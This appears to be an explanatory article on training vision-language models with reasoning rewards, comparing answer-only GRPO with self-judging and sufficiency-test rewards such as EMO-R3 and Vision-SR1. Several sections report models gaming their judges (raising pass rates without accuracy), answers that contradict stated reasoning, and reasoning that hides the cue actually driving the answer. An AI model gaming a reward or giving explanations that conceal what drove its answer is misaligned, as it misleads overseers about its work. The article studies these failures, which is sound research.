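# Rewarding a Model's Reasoning for Consistency with the Image: How Reflective Rewards Work and Where They Fail

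## How vision-language models are trained to reason, and four ways their reasoning can be wrong

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Asked a question about an image, it may name an object in a photograph or work out a number that isn't printed on a chart. *Reinforced MLLM*, a survey by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), describes the design that most of these models share. A vision component turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a large language model processes those vectors together with the words of the question and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Open vision-language models include Qwen-VL, InternVL and LLaVA, and closed ones include GPT-4o and Gemini.

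Since early 2025, many developers have trained vision-language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually the program scores only the final answer, so the reasoning can misdescribe the image or argue for a different answer without lowering the score. Researchers have responded with extra rewards that score the reasoning, often by asking the same model a question about it, such as whether the text fits the picture. The reasoning can have at least four different faults, and what such a reward can achieve depends on which one it is meant to catch.

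### Reinforcement learning from the final answer

A bar chart shows a firm's sales as 40 in 2021, 55 in 2022 and 70 in 2023. The question is how much sales rose from 2021 to 2023. An earlier reader answered 30, which is correct.

A rollout is one complete response that the training program samples from the model, including both reasoning and answer. The model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same chart and question produce different rollouts. An answer-only reward depends only on whether a rollout's final answer matches the reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) established this approach for text-only models. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI chose not to reward that content because patterns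 designed by people might limit what the model discovers, and because learned reward models are prone to reward gaming, where the score rises but the quality does not.

Vision-language researchers adopted the recipe with few changes. *Vision-G1* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and it freezes the vision encoder and trains only the language half of the model. *Trace* (2026) gives 0.95 for the answer and 0.05 for a readable output format, and places no restriction on the reasoning. As recently as October 2026, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) checked the answer with a program and used no learned reward model.

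Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turns these rewards into an update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method that needs a second network, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO gets that expectation from the rollouts themselves. It samples a group of them for one question and compares each with the group's average. The advantage of rollout i, with reward r_i, is

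A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation.

Suppose four rollouts on the chart question end in 30, 30, 30 and 25. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the mean μ is 0.75 and the standard deviation σ is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. If only one of the four had been correct, it would have received +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The update then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Clipping limits how far the probabilities can move in one step.

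When the reward depends only on the outcome, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a false sentence in the middle of a rollout that ends in a correct answer gets the same +0.58 as the answer.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. For example, if all four rollouts answer 30, μ is 1 and σ is 0. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Either way, the model learns nothing from that group's rewards. Equal rewards are common when groups are small. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, all its answers will be right in about 41% of groups of four, but in under 3% of groups of sixteen. DeepSeek-AI sampled sixteen rollouts per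 question, *Trace* samples eight, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* samples four.

Dividing by σ also lets a term with a small weight have a large effect. Suppose all four rollouts answer correctly under the *Trace* reward, but one breaks the output format. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.95, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the fourth had answered incorrectly. The weight of 0.05 cancels because nothing else varies within the group.

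### Four responses that all answer 30

Now let the model produce four rollouts that all end in 30.

| Response | Reasoning | Grounded | Sound | Agrees with its answer | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | The 2021 bar is at 30 and the 2023 bar at 60. 60 − 30 = 30. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bad step | The bars are at 40, 55 and 70. Sales rose by 15 in the first year. A rise always repeats, so the total is 2 × 15 = 30. | yes | no | yes | yes |
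| Switched answer | The bars are at 40 and 70. 70 − 40 = 25. | yes | no | no | no |
| Cued | The bars are at 40 and 70. 70 − 40 = 30. | yes | yes | yes | no |

An answer-only reward gives each of these responses a 1. A group containing only these responses produces no update. In a group that also has one wrong answer, each would be reinforced as strongly as a flawless response.

Grounding means that the statements in the reasoning are true of the image. The misread response contains two false statements, and it reaches 30 because both readings are off by the same amount. Grounding in this sense is largely unrelated to the philosophical symbol-grounding problem, which asks how symbols come to mean anything at all. Ungrounded reasoning is not rare in trained models. Kancheti and colleagues trained a model with a reward for answer and format, then had a second vision-language model check the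 visual claims in its reasoning sentence by sentence. The mean score was 72.7%, so more than a quarter of the claims failed. The checker can make mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of that size on their own.

Soundness means that each step follows from the facts and steps before it. (Logicians also require a sound argument to have true premises, which grounding covers here.) The bad-step response reads all three bars and does its sums correctly, but it assumes that a rise always repeats, which happens to hold on this chart. On a chart with bars at 40, 55 and 90, the same reasoning would again give 30, but the right answer would be 50. The misread response gets the bars wrong but reasons soundly, since subtracting one bar from the other would be right if they were at 30 and 60.

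Reasoning-answer agreement means that the conclusion reached in the reasoning is the answer the model gives. The switched-answer response derives 25 and then writes 30. Similar cases appear in published work. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, show a response that derives −11 but puts 10, the correct answer, in the final box. In an example from Kancheti and colleagues, the reasoning supports a lamp but the answer is a box. A check for agreement does not test the other properties. The judge in *Faithful GRPO* receives only text, and Kancheti and colleagues note that a response passes if it reasons wrongly about the image and answers accordingly. The misread and bad-step responses would both pass.

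If reasoning is grounded and sound, and it settles the question asked, then its conclusion is true. So a response whose correct answer contradicts its own conclusion must also have gone wrong earlier, as the switched-answer response does when it subtracts 40 from 70 and gets 25. If this contradiction is the only error, the final answer must be false. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found this in models that had been exposed to a misleading hint. The models reasoned correctly towards the true answer, then abruptly gave a different one. An answer-only reward rightly gives those responses nothing.

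The problem arises with responses whose final answer is correct. The switched-answer response has the same reasoning, word for word, as a rollout that makes the same faulty subtraction and then answers 25. In the group worked out above, the rollout whose answer matches its reasoning gets −1.73, and the one whose answer contradicts it gets +0.58. The update therefore favours dropping a wrong conclusion at the last moment over repairing the step that led to it. Jia and colleagues found that this kind of disagreement between reasoning and answer became more frequent as answer-only training went on.

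Reasoning is faithful when the stated reasoning is what produced the answer. The cued response reads the bars and subtracts correctly, but its answer of 30 came from the remark about the earlier reader. If the remark had put the rise at 45, the model would have answered 45 and written an explanation to match. A reader can't tell this from the response alone, so the table's last column is stipulated.

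It can happen because of how the model generates text. Zhou and colleagues write the process as two steps: the model samples its reasoning given the prompt, then samples the answer given the prompt and the reasoning. The prompt is still there at the second step. Nothing in the design obliges the answer to depend on the reasoning, and a cue in the question is as available to the model as the steps it has just written. (Attention to the image, for its part, tends to weaken as the reasoning gets longer.)

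*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly such cues can sway a model's answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, answered questions about the colours of polygons in 100 scenes. It got 50 right without any cue, 91 when marks on the image endorsed the right option, and 4 when they endorsed a wrong one, though the polygons were the same throughout. A reward based only on the answer would have credited all 91, but Rahimiakbar and colleagues say that such gains do not establish better visual reasoning. The model's explanations did little to reveal the cue. In one example, after a hint in the question, it reported a purple polygon as red and never mentioned the hint.

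A less artificial version of the same problem is that models answer from the phrasing of the question and general knowledge, without much use of the picture. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that such an answer looks like a grounded one until the image matters. But when they withheld the images, six open models scored only 1–9% on their benchmark. Even on the easier source questions, the same models scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it, so at least on those questions, most correct answers did need the picture. An explicit cue like the earlier reader's remark sways a model more than ordinary phrasing does, and training data full of such cues would make the problem worse.

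Researchers define faithfulness in several ways. Balasubramanian and colleagues count a biased response as faithful if the reasoning names the bias as a factor in the decision, so the cued response would pass if it said it was relying on the earlier reader. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, take a causal view. They cut the reasoning off after each token, force an early answer, and measure how much the probability of the final answer changes. If it hardly changes, the model had in effect settled on the answer before it reasoned. They distinguish this from whether an outsider could check the reasoning, and note that reasoning can be easy to check but have no causal link to the answer, as in the cued response. Their experiments used text-only models. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that tests that cut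 or edit the reasoning give the model text it would not normally see, and that some hidden factor may drive both the reasoning and the answer.

*Faithful GRPO* uses "faithful" more loosely, for reasoning that is grounded and agrees with its answer. The cued response is faithful by that standard but not in the causal sense. The misread response is faithful in the causal sense despite its errors, because misreading the bars led the model to answer 30.

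Checking the answer is still useful. *EMO-R3* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recognising emotions in pictures, argues that in mathematics and programming a wrong step almost inevitably leads to a wrong answer, so checking the answer indirectly constrains the reasoning. The check catches errors that change the result. As my chart shows, it misses errors that cancel out, rules that happen to hold, and answers that come from elsewhere. How often that happens depends on the question. A long derivation with a numerical result leaves little room for luck, but a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and many visual questions are multiple choice.

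### Rewards that look back at the reasoning

To compute a reflective reward, the training program gives the model's reasoning to a judge and scores the judge's verdict. The judge may be a separate model or the model in training, which is then called a self-judge. Fang and colleagues use a self-judge. After each rollout, their program shows the model the image again with the first step of its reasoning and asks whether the text can describe the image. "Yes" earns 1 and "No" earns 0. This happens only during training, so it doesn't slow the finished model. In the terms of Zhou and colleagues' survey, this is a process reward rather than an outcome reward. According to the survey, process rewards are only as good as the judgement of the intermediate steps, which is hard to automate.

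A reflective reward scores reasoning for its consistency with the image, not for phrases that sound reflective. While DeepSeek-AI was training its model on answers alone, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in the reasoning, as did passages in which the model went back over its steps. One could reward such phrases directly by searching the text for them, but any of the four responses could include "wait, let me check the bars again" and still have the same fault.

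Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, tested the effect of imitating the phrases. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on 55,000 worked answers containing such moments, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 31.8 to 21.3. They conclude that the model had learned to mimic self-reflection. However, fine-tuning on 25,000 examples chosen from a set without such moments lowered the average to 21.6. The phrases did not help, but the drop seems to come from imitation training in general.

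A reflective reward can distinguish between the four responses that all answer 30. If a perfect judge of grounding adds 1 to the reward when the reasoning is true of the chart, the misread response gets a total of 1 and the others get 2 each. The group had produced no update before, but now the misread response has a normalized advantage of −1.73 and the others have +0.58. A perfect judge of soundness would likewise single out the bad-step and switched-answer responses, and a perfect judge of agreement would single out only the switched-answer response.

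The grounding judge gives the cued response +0.58, and the other two judges would pass it as well. A model that had really read the bars and subtracted would have written the same words, so a judge that receives only the image and the response can't tell the two cases apart. Distinguishing them requires an intervention, such as changing the earlier reader's 30 to 45 and running the model again.

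## Asking the model whether its own description fits the image

EMO-R3, a method by Fang and colleagues, trains a small vision-language model to name the emotion that a picture evokes. They released it in February 2026 and presented it that June at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. During training, a program asks the model whether the description that opens its reasoning fits the picture, and which emotion the reasoning suggests.

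When a model labels emotions, its reasoning can easily disagree with its answer. Fang and colleagues fed the reasoning from ordinary GRPO rollouts back to the model and asked for the emotion, and the reply often differed from the rollout's own answer. In their example, the reasoning suggests amusement but the answer is fear.

### Two questions about one rollout

EMO-R3's prompt asks for three stages of reasoning before the answer. In stage one, the model names whatever in the scene might trigger an emotion, such as objects, actions, surroundings or faces. In stage two, it describes how a human observer would respond to them. In stage three, it decides whether the overall emotion is positive or negative, and how calm or excited. It then puts one emotion label in a box. For a photograph labeled "awe", the model might write that a tall waterfall drops into a misty gorge (stage one), that a visitor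 would feel small and amazed (stage two), and that the emotion is positive and excited (stage three), then answer "awe".

The consistency check is the yes/no question from the introduction, "Can the following text describe the image?" It covers only stage one and gives a reward of 1 for a "Yes". The coherence check covers stages one and two and leaves out the image. The judge reads the text and answers "Which emotion best describes the text above?", and the rollout gets 1 if the answer matches the dataset's label. Other researchers have developed the idea of judging the text without the image into a separate method. Each check has a weight of 0.05 in the total reward, compared with 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the format.

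The coherence check doesn't use the answer in the box, so it can reward reasoning that contradicts that answer. Suppose two rollouts both answer "fear" for the waterfall, where the correct answer is "awe", and both pass the consistency check. The rollout whose reasoning suggests fear earns 0.15 in total, while the one whose reasoning suggests awe earns 0.20 despite contradicting its own answer. When the answer is right, the check does favour agreement. A rollout that answers "awe" earns 1.00 if its reasoning suggests awe and 0.95 if it suggests something else. Neither check reads stage three, so a contradiction there doesn't lower the reward.

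Fang and colleagues don't make clear which model does the judging. They write that the model re-evaluates its own reasoning, but in their formulas the model in training is M_θ, where θ stands for the weights that training changes, and the judge is plain M. That could mean a frozen copy of the starting model, or it could be loose notation. They don't say which in the paper or in the README file published with their code. A frozen judge would apply the same standard throughout training, but the program would have to keep a second set of weights. If the model in training is also the judge, every update changes the judge too.

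### What the checks added to accuracy

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, and tested it on the emotion datasets EmoSet (eight categories), Emotion6 (six) and WebEmo (seven). They drew samples of 2,000 images from each dataset, ran every experiment three times and reported the median. To measure the effect of each part of the method, they trained on EmoSet with eight rollouts per question and added one part at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

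| Training | EmoSet | Emotion6 | WebEmo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.55 | 50.00 | 40.65 | 47.40 |
| GRPO | 75.45 | 57.91 | 49.40 | 60.92 |
| GRPO, three-stage prompt | 76.02 | 58.42 | 49.20 | 61.21 |
| GRPO, three-stage prompt, both checks | 76.40 | 59.26 | 49.70 | 61.79 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for 13.5 points of the improvement, the prompt for 0.29 and the two checks together for 0.58. Scores vary slightly with the sample of test images. With 2,000 images per dataset, the standard error of each average in the table is about 0.6 points, roughly the size of the gain from the checks.

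That comparison is a little too strict, since all the models were tested on the same images, and an image that two models both get right or both get wrong adds no noise to the difference between them. If the models with and without the checks differed on one image in ten, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 points. But training is random too, and a median of three runs doesn't show how much the runs varied.

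The test sets may also have been smaller than 2,000 images. With exactly 2,000 images, every score would be a multiple of 0.05, but none of the three trained models' scores on Emotion6 is a multiple of 0.05. All three scores would fit a set of 594 images, with 344, 347 and 352 correct answers. If the set was that size, the checks' largest gain in the table, 0.84 points on Emotion6, is a difference of five images, and the standard error of the average rises to about 0.8.

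The full method has somewhat better support. Fang and colleagues also trained on Emotion6 and repeated everything with four rollouts per question. EMO-R3 beat ordinary GRPO in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and its average was 0.53 points higher with four rollouts and 1.26 points higher with eight. The twelve comparisons are not independent, because each trained model accounts for three of them, but a small real gain seems more likely than none. However, the full method includes the three-stage prompt, and Fang and colleagues never added either check without the other. The coherence check uses the true label, so it may have helped only by giving the model a second signal about which emotion is correct. The yes/no question about the image may have contributed all of the 0.58 points or none of them.

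These figures also don't show whether the descriptions became truer. Kancheti and colleagues counted false statements before and after training their own models, but Fang and colleagues measured accuracy and made no such count for stage one. Their claim of better interpretability rests on one image, which they selected. On that image, the model trained with ordinary GRPO overlooked the blooming flowers and gave an answer that was inconsistent with its reasoning, while the EMO-R3 model did neither.

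### Why the yes/no question favours saying less

A longer description gives the judge more claims to reject. Suppose the judge accepts each claim with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and answers "Yes" only if it accepts them all. A description with n claims then passes with probability 0.9ⁿ. One that mentions only a waterfall passes 90% of the time, while one that also mentions the gorge, the mist, the ledge, the figure on it and the colour of the figure's coat passes 53% of the time.

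Some of this pressure to make fewer claims is useful, because dropping a doubtful guess improves the model's grounding. But the pressure exists even when every claim is true, as long as the judge sometimes rejects true claims. If the judge accepts each true claim independently with probability 0.98, a description with one claim passes 98% of the time, and a description with six passes 89% of the time. The wording of the question adds to the problem, because a text "can" describe an image if nothing in it conflicts with the image, and "an outdoor scene" can describe a large share of all photographs.

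GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a small weight doesn't always mean a small penalty. If every rollout in a group has the right answer and format but one fails this check, that rollout gets the same penalty as a lone wrong answer would, even though the check's weight is 0.05. Without the check, GRPO would learn nothing from such a group. The pressure towards short, safe descriptions should therefore be strongest on the questions the model already answers well.

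The coherence check discourages vague descriptions, but only weakly. "An outdoor scene" gives the judge no reason to choose awe over contentment, but stage two can supply one without any visual detail, for example by saying that a visitor would feel small and amazed. A rollout can therefore pass both checks with one safe claim in stage one and a strong hint at the emotion in stage two. Fang and colleagues don't report the length of EMO-R3's descriptions or the number of claims in them, so we don't know whether the descriptions became shorter or vaguer.

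The arithmetic depends on the judge weighing each claim separately. A judge that forms a general impression of the whole text would penalize long descriptions less, but it would also miss more false details. Another design would have the judge check each claim separately and then average the verdicts. Six claims at 0.9 average 0.9, the same as one claim, so the penalty for length disappears. The model could still raise its average by choosing obvious claims over informative ones.

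### How much a lenient judge can teach

A judge that accepts most descriptions rarely penalizes a good one, but it also gives the model little incentive to describe the image accurately. Suppose it accepts 95% of true descriptions and 70% of false ones. A model whose descriptions are always false receives an average reward of 0.70, and one whose descriptions are always true receives 0.95. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the 0.70 that both receive has no effect on training, and only the 0.25 difference favors true descriptions.

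The gap also determines how often the judge gives different verdicts to a true and a false description of the same image. It accepts only the true one in 28.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.30) and only the false one in 3.5% (0.05 × 0.70). In the remaining 68%, it gives both the same verdict.

Real vision-language models can be more lenient than that. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, on tests where the right answer is "yes" half the time. They report how often the model said yes and how often it was right, from which we can calculate how many true and how many false statements it accepted.

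| Test | What makes the "no" cases false | True accepted | False accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | The named object is not in the picture | 90.1% | 16.4% | 73.7 |
| NaturalBench | The caption fits a very similar picture | 95.9% | 75.5% | 20.4 |
| SugarCrepe | The caption has one small change | 99.6% | 84.5% | 15.1 |
| Winoground | The caption has the same words in another order | 98.8% | 92.0% | 6.8 |

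The model answers simple questions about objects fairly well, but it accepts almost all whole captions that are nearly right. EMO-R3's false descriptions probably resemble these captions more, because the model that writes them has the image as input and usually gets most of it right. At Winoground's acceptance rates, a true and a false description would get the same verdict 91% of the time.

LLaVA-1.5 is older and weaker than the model in EMO-R3, but other models share its leaning towards "yes". In *Vision-language Preference alignment for Reasoning*, or *VaPR* (2025), the base versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 all favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, even where the right answer was "no". Training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced this leaning, and the models then said "no" more often than "yes".

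Correcting the model's leaning towards "yes" helps only if it also widens the gap between how often the model accepts true captions and how often it accepts false ones. Chan and colleagues achieved this to some extent by changing the model's attention, the weight it gives each part of the input. They found that the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5 give much of their attention to the fixed text before the image. When they moved that attention to the image and the question, the model accepted 83% of the true Winoground captions and 68% of the false ones, and the gap grew from 6.8 points to 15.8. The same change lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 72.8% on MME, a test that depends more on recognising landmarks, artworks and whole scenes. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model relies by default on a coarse impression of the image and answers "yes" when that impression doesn't settle the question.

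A simpler change, which EMO-R3 does not make, would be to use the probability the judge assigns to "Yes" as the score instead of rounding it to 1. Two descriptions that both get a "Yes" could then receive different rewards. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports that for image captions, judge scores built from such probabilities tend to match human ratings better than scores without them.

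### The writer as its own judge

A separate judge could be just as lenient. The usual reasons for having the model judge itself are practical. The consistency check needs no labels, and the coherence check reuses the emotion labels already needed for the accuracy reward. Using the current model as the judge avoids loading a second one. The judge's replies are only about a word long, so two extra calls per rollout take far less computation than generating the rollout. Fang and colleagues found that the checks lengthened training somewhat, but less than proportionally, and added no computation when the trained model was used.

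There is also some reason to expect a model to catch its own mistakes. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) describes a case in which LLaVA-1.5 invents details in a long caption, then correctly says they are absent when asked short yes/no questions. This fits the table above, where the same model does well on questions about single objects. It also suggests that EMO-R3 loses part of the advantage of short questions by asking about all of stage one at once.

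Whether the model can catch a mistake depends on the cause. In the chart example from the introduction, the response put the 2021 bar at 30 when it was at 40. If the model usually reads the bar correctly and this rollout happened to draw an unlikely token, the model would probably reject the description when asked about it afresh. But if its vision component blurs the axis labels, the same blur affects its verdict as judge, and it accepts the reading of 30. Training on the judge's verdicts will not remove errors of this second kind, because the verdicts barely differ between true and false descriptions. As the chance errors disappear, these shared misreadings make up a growing part of the errors that remain.

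Koyama and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from Google, mistook some wood for beehives when captioning a picture and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other judges scored this caption below their own average. Gemini gave it 1.000, the highest possible score, though its captions averaged 0.761. One example can't show how common this is, and the score may reflect Gemini's bias toward its own text as well as the same error in both captioning and judging.

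Koyama and colleagues measured how much models favor their own captions. They had 12 vision-language models each write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, then had every model score every caption, once with human captions for reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores. A model that rates its own captions highly may simply write good captions, so they compared each judge's score for a writer with the other judges' scores for the same writer, after adjusting for how generous each judge was overall. The result is how many standard deviations higher than the average judge a model rates its own captions.

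All 12 models scored above zero for self-preference, both with and without reference captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger version of the model in EMO-R3, scored 0.49 with reference captions and 1.12 without them. EMO-R3's consistency check has no reference text, so 1.12 is the closer comparison. InternVL2.5-8B had the strongest preference, at about 3.0 in both settings. Using a related model as the judge may not help much, because models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another. Averaging the scores of five models reduced the preference to 0.15 and matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did alone, but it requires running other models, which self-judging avoids.

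It is less clear how much this matters within a GRPO group, where all the rollouts come from the same model. If the judge added a fixed bonus to its own text, every rollout would get it, and the bonus would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. With a yes/no verdict, the bonus instead turns some of the judge's "No" replies into "Yes", so the judge accepts more false descriptions and the reward gap between true and false ones narrows.

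A preference that varies between rollouts would do more damage. Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges like their own text because they find its wording probable, as earlier work on text-only judges suggests. If so, the judge would favour the most typical phrasing in a group of rollouts, and the reward would push descriptions towards stock phrases. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it compared different writers rather than several samples from one writer. It also covered only captions. For text-only models, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes another way to separate preference from quality, by comparing the judge's scores for its own responses with trusted reference judgments of the same responses.

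The judge may also drift if it is the model being trained. EMO-R3 does not reward correct verdicts. GRPO updates the model on the tokens of its rollouts, which don't include the judge's "Yes" or "No", so the model's skill as a judge can change only as a side effect. The measurements of this drift come from text-only models. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B learned to solve integrals from its own verdicts on its solutions. The verdicts were wrong about 10% of the time in each direction, and the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted slowly rose, but the model's actual performance still improved. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model for programming tasks chose the better of two successful attempts, and every ten training steps a program compared 200 of its choices with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed around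 0.6 to 0.7 and fell somewhat towards the end.

*DRACO* (2026) took the questions that GPT-5.4 had answered as judge during one training run and put them, word for word, to successive versions of the model in training. This is a cleaner way to measure a self-judge than training one model with a self-judge and another with an outside judge, because the two models soon write different things, and any difference between the verdicts could come from the judge or the text. The self-judge did well at only one of the judge's three tasks. It answered in single calls without any reasoning, so a more careful self-judge might agree with GPT-5.4 more often, though GPT-5.4 may itself be wrong. For a vision-language model, a researcher could save a set of images with descriptions that people have marked true or false, and have every version of the model score the same set. A shrinking gap between the scores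 for true and false descriptions would show drift directly. Fang and colleagues report no such test.

The writer can also learn what the judge will accept, which is worse than drift. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts about its solutions to school mathematics problems. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the researchers instead rewarded exact matches with the right answer, the pass rate hardly moved and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflated pass rate came from training on the judge's verdicts.

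The results for integrals and school mathematics may differ because the judges were not equally lenient. Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong solutions before training. The inflation was weaker when the same experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted only 13%. The judge of the integrals was stricter still, with error rates of about 10%. The three experiments differ in other ways too, and none involved images. Still, LLaVA-1.5 accepts at least 75% of nearly right captions, so it looks much more like Qwen3-4B than like the other two judges.

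A stronger, separate judge can fail in the same way. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a text model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B. At step 57 it wrote a fluent solution whose last line added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The judge accepted the solution, although the correct sum and the right answer were both 41.

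## Testing whether the description alone is enough to answer

A judge that only has to say yes or no can approve a solution that wrongly adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The training program can instead give the judge the harder job of answering the question itself, using the model's description but not the image. The program then compares the judge's answer with the reference answer. This is called a sufficiency test, and the judge in this role is called the solver.

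### A second attempt without the image

Vision-SR1, a training method that Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* and later revised, relies on this test. The model writes a description of the image, then its reasoning, then an answer. Li and colleagues instruct it to put everything the question requires into the description, so that the reasoning doesn't need another look at the image. After each rollout, the program prompts the same model again with only the question q and the description c. The model gives a new answer â, and the description earns

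r_visual = 1 if â = a*, otherwise 0

where a* is the reference answer. The answer in the original rollout earns a separate reward of 1 if it is correct. In the first version of the paper, the program added the two rewards together with a smaller one for the format, while the revised version computes a separate advantage for each.

The second pass slows training. In one example, a run took 13 hours with it and 10.5 hours without it, an increase of 24%, although Li and colleagues put the overhead at 10–15% in one place and roughly 20% in another.

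Using the trained model as the solver is less risky than using it as a yes/no judge, because the reference answer comes from outside the model. A model that learns to write whatever it would approve still gets no reward unless the solver reaches the reference answer.

Vision-SR1 also favours longer descriptions, whereas EMO-R3's yes/no question favours short ones. In Vision-SR1, an extra claim lowers the reward only if it misleads the solver, but leaving out a fact can forfeit the whole reward. EMO-R3's coherence check also tests sufficiency, but it uses the same question every time.

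### What passes on the bar chart

The chart from the introduction has bars at 40, 55 and 70, and the question is how much sales rose from the first year to the last. Here are five descriptions a model might write, each with the solver's likely reply.

| Description | True of the chart | Solver's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bars are at 40, 55 and 70. | yes | 70 − 40 = 30 | 1 |
| The 2021 bar is at 30 and the 2023 bar at 70. | no | 70 − 30 = 40 | 0 |
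| The 2021 bar is at 30 and the 2023 bar at 60. | no | 60 − 30 = 30 | 1 |
| The chart shows a rise of 30. | yes | 30 | 1 |
| The bars get taller from left to right. | yes | a guess | usually 0 |

In the first two rows, the test works as intended. A true and complete description passes, and a misreading that changes the result fails, even though nobody labelled the heights of the bars.

The third description makes two false statements but still passes, because the question depends only on the difference between the bars, and any two readings 30 apart give the right answer. The test therefore catches false statements only when they change the answer, and misses unrelated errors such as the wrong colour for the bars.

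The fourth description leaks the answer, so the solver only has to copy it. The statement is true, but a reader can't check it against the chart without doing the reading and subtraction that the model was supposed to show. If the model reached 30 through faulty reasoning or by copying it from somewhere, the description wouldn't show that.

The last description is true but doesn't contain enough information. If the question has four options, the solver will still pick the right one a quarter of the time by guessing. If it also answers correctly from a good description 90% of the time, the test scores the good description higher in 67.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.75), the uninformative one higher in 2.5%, and the two equally in the remaining 30%. This is a much clearer signal than the lenient yes/no judge gave in the previous section, where the true description won only 28.5% of the time.

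General knowledge or the wording of the question, as well as a lucky guess, can lead the solver to the right answer without help from the description. The chart question, which the solver receives in full, includes a remark that an earlier reader had answered 30. If the solver relies on that remark, even an empty description passes.

The test doesn't score the reasoning. The solver works out the answer itself, so the bad-step response from the introduction gets the full reward for its description, even though its reasoning relies on the assumption that a rise always repeats. But a good description loses its reward if the solver makes a mistake, which matters most for small models and hard mathematics.

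Li and colleagues call a description "visually faithful" if it passes this test. They support this by arguing that answer-only training mainly strengthens the answer's dependence on the question, whereas the visual reward enforces high mutual information between the description and the image. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I think the second claim is too strong, because the description only has to supply what the solver needs, beyond the question, to choose the right answer. With four equally likely options, that is two bits, which "a rise of 30" supplies.

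### What Vision-SR1 added to accuracy

Li and colleagues trained three open models with Vision-SR1 and, for comparison, with an answer-only reward. Both methods used the same 47,000 examples, which cover mathematics, science and general visual questions. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer-only reward | Vision-SR1 | Difference between the two |
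|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 1.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |

Vision-SR1 scored higher in 20 of the 21 comparisons, all but the smallest model on the mathematics benchmark MATH-Vision. The gain is therefore probably real, but it is small, and part of it comes from one model's result on one benchmark. MiMo-VL-7B improved by 11.1 points on VisNumBench, a test of judging numbers and quantities by eye. Without that benchmark, its average gain would be 2.3 points.

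The paper makes the gain look larger than it is. Its text compares Vision-SR1's score of 52.2 with 44.5 for the competing method, Vision-R1, but the 44.5 comes from a published model trained only on mathematics. When Li and colleagues retrained Vision-R1 on their own 47,000 examples, it scored 50.7.

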